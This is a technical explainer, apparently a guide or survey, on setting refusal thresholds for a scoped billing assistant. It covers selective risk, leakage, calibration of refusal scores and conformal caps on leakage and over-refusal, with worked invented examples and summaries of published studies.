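Suppose the invented billing assistant gets 10% of in-scope requests wrong. With 4% of requests out of scope, $m$ is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.136. To meet a 5% target, the assistant must refuse at least 0.086/0.95, or 9.1%, of all requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 1,360 would lead to a loss if answered, and the assistant has to refuse at least 906 of them, even with a perfect score.

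A perfect scope gate would refuse all 400 out-of-scope requests, but the model would still get 960 of the remaining 9,600 wrong, an error rate of 10%. To get below that, the company needs a second score that tracks correctness, or a better model.

The floor is only as reliable as the estimate of $m$. If the 0.136 came from 1,000 labelled requests, Kotte's allowance for sampling error would lower the floor from 9.1% to about 5.0%. A cruder formula, $1-a/m$, would put the minimum refusal rate here at 63%. Kotte checked both formulas on 159 combinations of model, dataset and target in which $m$ was above the target. An ideal gate with access to every loss never refused less than the floor, but in 156 of the combinations it refused less than the cruder formula's minimum.

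### Why real gates refuse more

Kotte splits the refusals above the floor into two parts, one of which depends on how the losses are spread. The floor assumes that every refused request has the maximum loss, but there may not be enough such requests. Suppose half of all answers have a loss of 1, half have a loss of 0, and the target is 0.25. The floor is one third of requests, and an ideal gate can reach it by refusing only answers with a loss of 1. If the losses are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5 and the floor is still one third, but the ideal gate has to refuse half of the requests, an extra sixth of the total.

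This part is zero whenever answers are either right or wrong, as in the billing example. It matters if the company gives partial credit, for example when the assistant explains three of the four charges on a bill correctly.

The other part comes from poor ranking. For the ten requests in the table, a 12.5% target has a floor of 20%, or two refusals. The gate reaches that target only at 20% coverage, so it refuses eight requests, six more than an ideal ordering would. The tariff question causes this gap because it has a low refusal score even though the model gets it wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier had a similar but smaller gap. With a 1% target, the floor for a network with 6.5% errors is about 5.5%, and their method refused 21%. Some of that difference is the safety margin the method needs for its guarantee.

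The second part, "poor ranking", can be harder to fix than its name suggests. Suppose the model gets each billing question wrong at random 10% of the time. The best possible score before the model answers is then 0.1 for every question. That score is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on it can bring the risk down to 5%. A check on the finished answer might still catch some mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a finer split into unpredictable outcomes, ranking errors, the limits of the model and sampling noise. They find that common ways of recalibrating a score barely help, because they rescale the numbers but hardly change the order of the requests.

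Using separate scores for scope and correctness can improve the ranking. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave image classifiers one score for detecting out-of-scope inputs and another for detecting wrong answers, each with its own threshold. This helped considerably when the out-of-scope images looked very different from the training data, but only slightly when they looked similar. For a billing assistant, using two scores might help more with requests for history essays than with questions about a rival's tariff.

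### Kotte's tests

Kotte tested how often a risk target can be certified in practice, using six open models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models extracted names from text, answered trivia, search and multiple-choice exam questions, and filled in JSON, a structured data format. The test covered 716 configurations, which combined the models with eight datasets, up to six confidence scores and four risk targets from 5% to 20%.

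A configuration passed if the calibration data showed, with 90% confidence, that some threshold kept the selective risk within the target. Kotte used three statistical bounds. The loosest, which adds the most safety margin, certified 51 configurations, the middle one 72 and the tightest 80. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data in the main run.

| Task | Average loss with no refusals | Certified, loosest bound | Certified, tightest bound |
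|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in JSON | 3% | 47 of 88 | 72 of 88 |
| Extracting names | 36% to 54% | 2 of 324 | 4 of 324 |
| Answering questions | 44% to 80% | 1 of 160 | 2 of 160 |
| Multiple choice | 33% to 52% | 1 of 144 | 2 of 144 |

The tightest bound added 29 certifications, but 25 of them were on the JSON task, where the models were already good. Among the 51 configurations that all three bounds certified, it reduced the average share of refusals from 7.6% to 6.2%. A tighter bound removes some of the safety margin, but it can't take refusals below the floor. A better model lowers the floor itself, as two sizes of the same Qwen model show with a 10% target:

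| Dataset | Average loss, 3B | Floor, 3B | Average loss, 72B | Floor, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news articles | 42% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Trivia questions | 55% | 50% | 27% | 19% |
| Search questions | 84% | 82% | 70% | 67% |
| Humanities exams | 35% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

The same applies to the invented billing assistant. If a better model cut its wrong answers from 10% to 5%, the floor for a 5% target would fall from 9.1% to 4.0%. The choice of bound matters more when labels are scarce. With only a tenth of the data for calibration, the tightest bound certified 4.2% of configurations and the loosest 1.1%.

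Kotte concludes that difficulty depends on the ratio of the average loss to the target, and not on the bound or the score. The claim about the score seems too strong. When the average loss is above the target, the assistant has to refuse some requests, but refusing at least 8% or 16% of them might be quite acceptable. The 72B model still failed to certify any of these four datasets at 10%, but Kotte ran it with only two of the six scores. On the news articles, those two scores were barely better than chance at telling good answers from bad ones, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.54. Kotte also tried combining scores, which certified nothing new but raised that area by only 0.004 on average. The experiments therefore don't show what a much better score could do.

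### How a low selective risk can hide leaks

When out-of-scope requests are rare, even a gate that answers all of them can have a low selective risk. The next table uses the 10,000 invented requests, of which 400 are out of scope, and assumes that the gate answers every in-scope request.

| Leakage rate (invented) | Leaks | Selective risk if all billing answers are right | Selective risk if 10% are wrong |
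|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 200 | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 24% | 96 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

If the billing answers are all correct, the company can meet a 5% target for selective risk without a scope gate. Even a 1% target allows the assistant to answer almost a quarter of out-of-scope requests. If 10% of the billing answers are wrong, adding a perfect scope gate lowers the selective risk by only 3.6 percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in the model.

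A gate that is ideal by this measure can still let the assistant answer every out-of-scope request. In the earlier calculation, the assistant had to refuse 906 of the 1,360 requests that lead to a loss, but any 906 would do. If it refused 906 of the 960 billing requests it would get wrong and answered all 400 out-of-scope requests, the selective risk would be just under 5% and the leakage rate would be 100%. Weighting the losses by the invented costs makes this outcome more likely, because a wrong answer then counts ten times as much as a leak, and an ideal gate would first refuse the billing requests the assistant would get wrong.

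A company that cares about leaks therefore needs a separate limit on the leakage rate, and enough out-of-scope requests to check whether the assistant stays under it. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 40 out-of-scope ones. Even if the assistant refused all 40, the company could be 95% confident only that the leakage rate was below about 7%.

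## Whether refusal confidence can be trusted

A company that calculates a refusal threshold of 0.8 from its costs assumes that the gate's scores are probabilities. If only 43% of the requests scored around 0.8 are out of scope, most of the requests refused at that score are legitimate. A gate can separate in-scope from out-of-scope requests well and still be miscalibrated, so the company has to test calibration as well as accuracy.

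### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The company sorts labelled requests into groups by score, finds the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of out-of-scope requests, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_m - \text{share out of scope}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of requests in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. The next table uses the five invented groups from the section on costs and adds invented scores.

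| Invented example | Requests | Average score | Share out of scope | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9,020 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.0070 |
| Group 2 | 540 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.0068 |
| Group 3 | 140 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.0059 |
| Group 4 | 98 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| Group 5 | 202 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |

The error is only 2.1%, but with a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would refuse group 3, and the total cost would be 460, compared with 400 without a gate. Group 3 has a gap of 42 percentage points but only 1.4% of the requests, so it barely affects the average. The gaps in groups near the threshold matter much more to the company than the overall error.

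Studies of safety classifiers usually measure a slightly different kind of calibration, comparing a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. A refusal score of 0.05 then counts as 95% confidence that the request is in scope, so it is grouped with a score of 0.95. Overconfidence at one end of the scale can therefore cancel out underconfidence at the other.

### Calibration and ranking

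Suppose a gate scores every in-scope request at 0.90 and every out-of-scope request at 0.91. It ranks the requests perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.8 it refuses all of them, for a total penalty of 38,400. A second gate that scores every request at 0.04 is perfectly calibrated, since 4% of requests are out of scope, but it is useless because in-scope and out-of-scope requests get the same score.

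A threshold calculated from costs needs calibrated scores, at least near the threshold. A company with enough labelled requests can avoid this requirement by trying every threshold on them and keeping the one with the lowest cost. In the table, any threshold between 0.85 and 0.95 refuses only groups 4 and 5 and reduces the cost to 200. This method only needs scores that rank requests well, but the labelled requests must have the same mix as real traffic, and the company has to repeat the search whenever its costs change.

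Conformal thresholds, which use labelled requests to keep an error rate below a limit, don't need calibrated scores either. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) studied a gate that decides when a simple model can replace an expensive one. If the gate's score is 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, their procedure compensates with a stricter threshold. Recalibrating the gate cut its calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs sent to the simple model by at most 2.5 percentage points.

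Poor ranking by the gate does more damage. When few inputs were safe for the simple model and the gate was bad at identifying them, the procedure sent the simple model no inputs at all. The guarantee still held, but the gate was useless. These experiments used tables of numbers, so the 2.5-point figure may not apply to chatbots.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

*Temperature scaling* adjusts every score with a single number, $T$. It divides the model's logits, the raw values behind its probabilities, by $T$ before they are converted to probabilities. For a gate with two verdicts, this raises the odds to the power $1/T$. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, so a temperature of 2 reduces the odds to about 4.4, or a probability of 0.81. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A developer chooses the $T$ that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled requests.

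Temperature scaling suits a gate whose scores are too close to 0 or 1 in both directions. It keeps the requests in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. It also never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't correct group 3, where 0.85 ought to be 0.43. Platt scaling is similar but also fits a shift, so it can move scores across 0.5. The earlier correction for rare out-of-scope requests, which divides the odds by 24, is a shift of this kind.

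*Isotonic regression* replaces the scores with observed frequencies while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If a group has a smaller share of out-of-scope requests than the group below it, the method merges them and gives both the combined share. The shares in the table already rise from group to group, so no merging is needed, and the method would replace 0.85 with 0.43 and 0.95 with 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would then refuse only requests in groups 4 and 5.

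The weakness is that some of the steps are based on few labels. Group 4 has 98 requests, so its 0.82 is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and the true value could be on either side of the threshold. This matters little, because refusing and answering are almost equally good choices at that point.

### Where a refusal score comes from

| Source | What the number is | What the company needs |
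|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Estimated probability of the label "out of scope" | Labelled or synthetic training requests |
| Refusal token | Probability that the model starts its reply with a refusal marker | Fine-tuning and access to token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes when asked | Any model |
| Agreement between samples | Share of repeated replies that refuse | Any model, at several times the computing cost |
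| Probe | Output of a small network that reads the model's activations | Access to activations, and labelled requests |

The best direct evidence about scope comes from Chua and colleagues. Their better classifier's probabilities closely matched the observed share of off-topic requests, particularly at high confidence. But the requests were synthetic and half of them were off-topic, so the company would have to adjust the scores for the rarity of off-topic requests before using them.

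Most other evidence concerns *guard models*, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They converted the logits for the two possible verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", into probabilities that add up to 1. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' prompts, 14.4%, but its error ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on another. On prompts written to get past safety rules, it classified very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

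Part of the trouble seems to be that single words sway these models. The original Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 76% for a blank input, but 18% for an input consisting only of the word "unsafe". A scope gate could have the same weakness with the word "bill", which would make its scores least reliable on requests like the history essay disguised as a billing query.

Temperature scaling had limited benefit. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others, as a company without suitable labels would have to. WildGuard's average error fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on chatbot replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also corrected each model using its verdict on a blank input, which needs no labels. This improved most guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%.

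Newer guards are sometimes better calibrated. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to give the same verdict on paraphrases of a request cut their calibration error by 35% to 40%, but one of the 8-billion-parameter versions still had an error of 23%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best average calibration error was 8.75%, and Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers, but its confidence was less reliable. That paper also counts the examples that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. A company would probably learn more from this count than from the average error, because a moderate change in the threshold doesn't catch such mistakes.

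Reasoning before the verdict can make a guard's confidence score useless for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares guards for text and images. A guard that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, and rescaling its scores with a single temperature cut this to 1.5%. A guard that reasons first put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, presumably because the verdict is settled by the time the model writes it. When allowed to block only 1% of harmless inputs, it kept about a tenth of its recall. Recalibration can't fix this because it can't separate requests with the same score.

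### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce its own refusal score. They added one special token to the start of every refusal in the training data and another to the start of every normal answer. The trained model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else, so a developer can read the probability of the refusal token and force a refusal whenever it exceeds a threshold. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer.

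With ordinary sampling, the model wrongly refused 13% of the requests it should have answered. Forcing a refusal whenever its probability exceeded 0.1 raised this to 23%, while correct refusals rose by between 0.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the category. Using a separate token for each reason to refuse worked better. Lowering the threshold for two of the five categories raised correct refusals in them by 5 and 8 percentage points, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. For the billing assistant, this suggests using one token for "out of scope" and another for "I don't know", each with its own threshold.

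The training data also included about 1,000 borderline requests, which resemble forbidden ones but deserve an answer. Without them, the model wrongly refused 33% of borderline requests in the test instead of 13%. A billing company could use questions like the late-fee sum as its borderline examples.

Jain and colleagues report that a temperature of 2 lowered one version of the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.08. Their measure compares the token's probability with how often the model refuses, so it doesn't show whether the model should have refused. A model that confidently refuses every complaint letter would score well even if the company wants those letters written. The token also doesn't fully determine the reply, since the model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after the token for a normal answer.

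### Stated confidence, repeated samples and probes

Any model can be asked how confident it is, and OpenAI's off-topic check relies on this stated confidence, but OpenAI's documentation gives no calibration figures. The general evidence isn't encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence would worsen the underconfidence on easy tasks.

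Measuring agreement between samples avoids asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but the scores are coarse. Ten replies allow only eleven possible scores, too few for a threshold of 0.99. Models also tend to give the same type of reply each time. When Jain and colleagues sampled five replies to each request, all five were of the same type for 87% of requests with the refusal token and 81% without it. A score based on those samples would be 0 or 1 for most requests, including those where the model makes the same mistake five times.

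Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal representations, can use information that is missing from the model's answer to a direct question. Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect questions that a document doesn't answer, and these consistently did better than asking the models directly. This is a good reason to try a probe where the activations are available, although better detection doesn't guarantee calibrated scores.

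### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The company could skip the external score and state the threshold in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose this for benchmark questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* because most benchmarks give zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They call a model "behaviorally calibrated" if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

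The preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a confidence target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, but its own formula, $t/(1-t)$, gives a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds. A 2026 version in *Nature* uses a different scale, on which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, so the two scales are equivalent. Kalai and colleagues tested this scoring on four frontier models. All four abstained more as the target rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

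### A test on twelve checkpoints

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Dongsun Moon, November 2026) tested whether open models follow such a target. Moon used twelve checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For the main comparison, they answered 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. Moon stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording, then repeated the test with an added instruction to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain".

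| Share of questions on which models abstained | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, threshold only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B), threshold only | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the extra line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B), threshold only | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
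| OLMo 3.1 (32B), with the extra line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But making the threshold stricter, from 0.5 to 0.9, reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The 91% alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the models were carefully following a demanding threshold.

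In all eight additional models, abstention changed by between −0.6 and +4.8 points with the extra line. Models already abstaining on 93% of questions had little room to go higher, but Phi-4 had plenty of room and its abstention rose by only about 3 points.

Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold can't consistently answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one checkpoint. The extra line made the decisions much more consistent, but mainly because the models declined nearly everything.

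The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon used a prompt that showed a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct and repeated the threshold. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but with the extra line its abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. So a model that can compare a stated probability with a threshold may not do the same for its own answers.

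Training didn't solve the problem either. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A real assistant's system prompt contains many such lines, and any of them might have a similar effect.

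### The same threshold outside the model

For comparison, Moon applied the threshold in ordinary code. Each model answered every question. In a new chat, it saw its answer and had to choose between "True" and "False", and Moon used the probability of "True" as the score. Isotonic regression converted this score into a probability that the answer was correct, and the code returned the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The regression used labels from the same 500 questions, but each prediction was based only on labels from other questions.

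| Threshold | Answered: prompt with extra line | Answered: external threshold | Accuracy of answers: prompt | Accuracy of answers: external | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 0.006 |

With the external threshold, the assistant answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, as intended. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1, this method clearly scores higher than the other at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, the difference could easily be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods score within 0.01 of what the assistant would get by abstaining on every question.

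The external threshold was poorly set when the labels came from a different dataset. After calibration on TriviaQA, it answered 29% of PopQA questions at 0.75 and scored 0.071 below the prompt with the extra line. Never answering would have scored higher. After calibration on PopQA, the threshold was too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat the prompt by 0.104 at 0.5. Both errors probably occurred because the same raw score meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. If a billing company calibrated its assistant on simple questions about due dates, the assistant could likewise answer too many questions about old tariffs.

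Recalibration is still worthwhile, since the raw score at 0.75 did worse than abstaining on everything. In a separate test on OLMo 3, recalibrating with 100 labelled questions was not enough to beat abstaining on everything at 0.75, but 200 were enough, and using 2,540 improved the result only a little more.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

Models may ignore an instructed threshold and still use confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured its confidence from the token probabilities, recalibrated with a temperature of 4.1. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and an increase of 0.1 in its first-round confidence made it about 12 percentage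 points less likely to abstain. Although it skipped more than half of the questions, its accuracy rose only from 64% when it had to answer everything to 69% on the questions it chose to answer.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5%, when they pushed confidence down, to 7.0%, when they pushed it up.

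The paper attributes 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. That percentage is not very informative, because the model picks the option with the highest probability, so a measure that includes the probability of abstaining is almost the same as the outcome itself.

Between the two extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59% to 54%. Gemma's confidence strongly affected how often it answered but poorly predicted which questions it would get right. A probe on its activations did no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

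Kumaran and colleagues also stated thresholds in the prompt. Unlike Moon's smaller models, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked better. Newer models may follow thresholds more closely. A company can test this by sending the same requests with a loose and a strict threshold and counting how many decisions change in the right direction.

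### Confidence that a request is out of scope

Nearly all of these experiments on prompts and abstention concern a model's confidence that its answer is right. That confidence is relevant to the billing assistant's invented penalty of 10 for wrong answers, but it doesn't help the assistant decide whether to refuse a request for a cover letter, which it can write well. None of the studies tested an instruction to refuse when the model is more than 80% sure that a request is off-topic, so we don't know how well models would follow it.

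Research on *intent detection*, which sorts customers' messages into known types such as "pay a bill", is more closely related to this question. *DROID* (2025) describes low confidence in the most likely type as a brittle sign that a message fits none of them, and instead uses a trained classifier with a single threshold, tuned only on in-scope messages. Tuning this way is convenient before launch and can keep over-refusal low, but it can't measure how many out-of-scope messages get through.

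Once an assistant is live, the company can check calibration near the threshold with fairly little labeling. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 14 from group 3 in the invented example, but the company can instead pick 100 logged requests with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and have people label them. If about 43 are out of scope, the sampling error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the company can be confident that the true share is well below 80%. Selecting by score doesn't bias this check, because calibration concerns requests with a given score, but the company can't use the same 100 labels to estimate the leakage rate.

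## Conformal thresholds and what they promise

A company can cap its leakage rate even if it doesn't trust the gate's scores as probabilities. Conformal methods use the scores only to rank requests, and the company then sets the threshold by counting labelled requests. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) traces these methods to work by Vladimir Vovk and others in the late 1990s. The cap holds for any gate, as long as new requests are exchangeable with the labelled ones, but a bad gate can meet it only by refusing many customers.

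### A cap on the leakage rate

To cap the leakage rate at $a$, the company takes four steps:

1. Collect $n$ out-of-scope requests that nobody used to train the gate.
2. Score them with the gate and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply $a$ by $n+1$ and round down to a whole number, $k$.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, so that the assistant refuses any request scoring at or above it.

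The proof is about the rank of the next out-of-scope request. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new request leaks only if it scores below the $k$-th lowest calibration score. In that case at most $k-1$ calibration requests score lower than it does, so it is one of the $k$ lowest among all $n+1$ requests. Exchangeability makes each of the $n+1$ ranks equally likely, and therefore

$$P(\text{leak}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le a.$$

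Ties can only reduce this probability, because the assistant refuses a request that scores exactly at the threshold.

Suppose the invented billing company has 199 labelled out-of-scope requests and wants a 5% cap. Then $k$ is 0.05 × 200 = 10, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The next out-of-scope request is equally likely to take any of 200 ranks and leaks if it is among the ten lowest, so its probability of leaking is exactly 5%.

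The extra 1 in $n+1$ counts the new request. Suppose someone with 200 calibration requests sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so that ten of them, or 5%, score below it. A new request would then leak with probability 11/201, or about 5.5%.

The proof does not depend on how good the gate is. A gate that assigns scores at random also meets the 5% cap, but it refuses about 95% of customers. The invented gate from the section on costs meets the same cap while refusing only 600 of 9,600 customers.

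Labelling mistakes matter more here than in most uses of the same data, because the threshold depends on the lowest few scores. If a third of the requests labelled out of scope were really billing questions, as in the earlier invented example, the tenth-lowest of 199 scores would probably come from a billing question, and the assistant would refuse most customers. A second reader should therefore check the lowest-scoring requests in the file before anyone computes a threshold. The reader should also check the in-scope requests with high scores, because correcting mistakes at only one end of the scale would bias the file.

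### How many requests a cap needs

The method needs $k$ to be at least 1, so $n+1$ must be at least $1/a$. A 1% cap takes at least 99 out-of-scope requests, and a 0.1% cap takes at least 999. With only 50 requests, even the lowest score is too high a threshold for a 1% cap, because a new request has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lower still. Without assumptions about the scores, the only threshold that always respects the cap is one that refuses everything. (A gate could also ignore the scores and answer 1% of requests at random, which would meet the cap and be useless.)

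The next table adds the number of random requests the invented company would have to label, given that 4% of requests are out of scope. The third column covers a stricter version of the cap, explained below.

| Cap on leakage | Fewest out-of-scope requests | Fewest for 95% confidence | Random requests to label for each (invented traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 475 or 1,475 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 2,475 or 7,475 |
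| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 24,975 or 74,875 |

The calibration set needs to include requests with low refusal scores, because the out-of-scope requests that leak are among them. Labelling only requests with high scores would take less work and still capture most of the out-of-scope ones, but the resulting threshold would be too high.

When the file is the minimum size, the threshold is its lowest score. One odd request, such as an essay disguised as a billing query, can therefore determine how many customers the assistant refuses.

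### One calibration set gives one leakage rate

The 5% leakage rate is an average over calibration sets. If the company collected another 199 requests, it would get a different tenth-lowest score and a different leakage rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, for conformal guarantees in general, the error rate from any one calibration set is not exactly the nominal rate, no matter how many new cases it is tested on.

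When requests are independent and no scores are tied, the leakage rate at the $k$-th lowest score exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, a result that *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits to Vovk in 2012. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves it by replacing each score with the share of the population that scores below it. These shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The leakage rate is the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ shares, which has this Beta distribution.

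With $n = 199$ and $k = 10$, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{201}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

In nine out of ten draws of the calibration set, the leakage rate lies between about 2.7% and 7.8%. It exceeds 5% in 46% of draws, so a company would often be wrong to read "at most 5%" as a statement about its own assistant. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the leakage rate's distribution, while the tail determines how often a company gets a calibration set that produces a high rate.

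The company can instead ask for 95% confidence that its own leakage rate is at most 5%. It then takes the largest $k$ for which

$$P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n, a) \le k-1\bigr) \le 0.05.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the true leakage rate at the $k$-th lowest score exceeds $a$. With 199 requests and a 5% cap, this chance is 2.7% for $k = 5$ and 6.4% for $k = 6$, so the company must use the fifth-lowest score. The average leakage rate falls to 2.5%.

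In the invented example, this extra confidence could mean refusing many more customers. Group 1 contains 9,000 customers and 20 out-of-scope requests, and at a leakage rate of 2.5% the assistant can answer only 10 of those 20. If the gate can't tell the requests in group 1 apart, it has to refuse half of the 9,000 customers too, which raises the total from 600 refused customers to 5,100, or 53%. More labels would reduce the number of refusals. With 1,999 labelled out-of-scope requests, $k$ is 84, the average leakage rate is 4.2%, and the assistant refuses about 2,040 customers, which is still 21% because the gate is poor at this end of the scale.

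### Capping over-refusal as well

The same argument gives a cap on the over-refusal rate. The company takes $m$ in-scope requests, multiplies its cap $b$ by $m+1$, rounds down to get $j$, and sets the threshold just above the $j$-th highest score. A new in-scope request is refused only if its score is among the $j$ highest of all $m+1$, which happens with probability at most $b$. For a 1% cap and 999 in-scope requests, $j$ is 10. In-scope requests are easy to collect, since about 1,040 randomly chosen requests would include 999 of them.

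The company can always meet either cap alone, because refusing everything prevents leaks and answering everything prevents over-refusals, but the two caps may conflict. The leakage cap sets an upper limit on the threshold and the over-refusal cap sets a lower limit, so the company can meet both only if the lower limit is not above the upper one. With the invented gate, caps of 15% on leakage and 2% on over-refusal are compatible, but the earlier caps of 5% and 1% are not. More labels wouldn't make the earlier caps compatible, because the scores of the two classes overlap too much. If the company uses the 95% version of each cap and finds a threshold that satisfies both, it can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

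A company whose caps conflict can set two thresholds and pass the requests that fall between them to staff. In the invented example, the assistant could answer group 1, refuse groups 4 and 5, and pass on groups 2 and 3, which would send staff 680 of the 10,000 requests. The assistant would answer 5% of out-of-scope requests and refuse 0.2% of customers.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tested a cap of this kind on images. The system was allowed to reject at most 5% of familiar photographs as foreign. For the photographs it accepted, it returned a set of labels that had to include the right one at least 99% of the time. With 8,000 calibration photographs, both limits held at the intended 90% confidence, and the system still recognised more than 99% of images from another collection as foreign. Shrunken photographs from a different collection are probably much easier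 to distinguish from familiar ones than a question about a rival's tariff is from a billing question.

### Capping expected loss

A leakage cap doesn't limit wrong answers to billing questions. To limit those, the company can control the expected loss, which counts the same mistakes as selective risk but divides them by all requests instead of only the answered ones.

Suppose the invented gate has a leakage rate of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 3%, and the model is wrong on 10% of the billing questions it answers. Out of 10,000 requests, there are 20 leaks and about 931 wrong answers. The expected loss is 951 out of all 10,000 requests, or 9.5%, and the selective risk is 951 out of the 9,332 requests answered, or 10.2%. The two rates are close because the assistant answers most requests.

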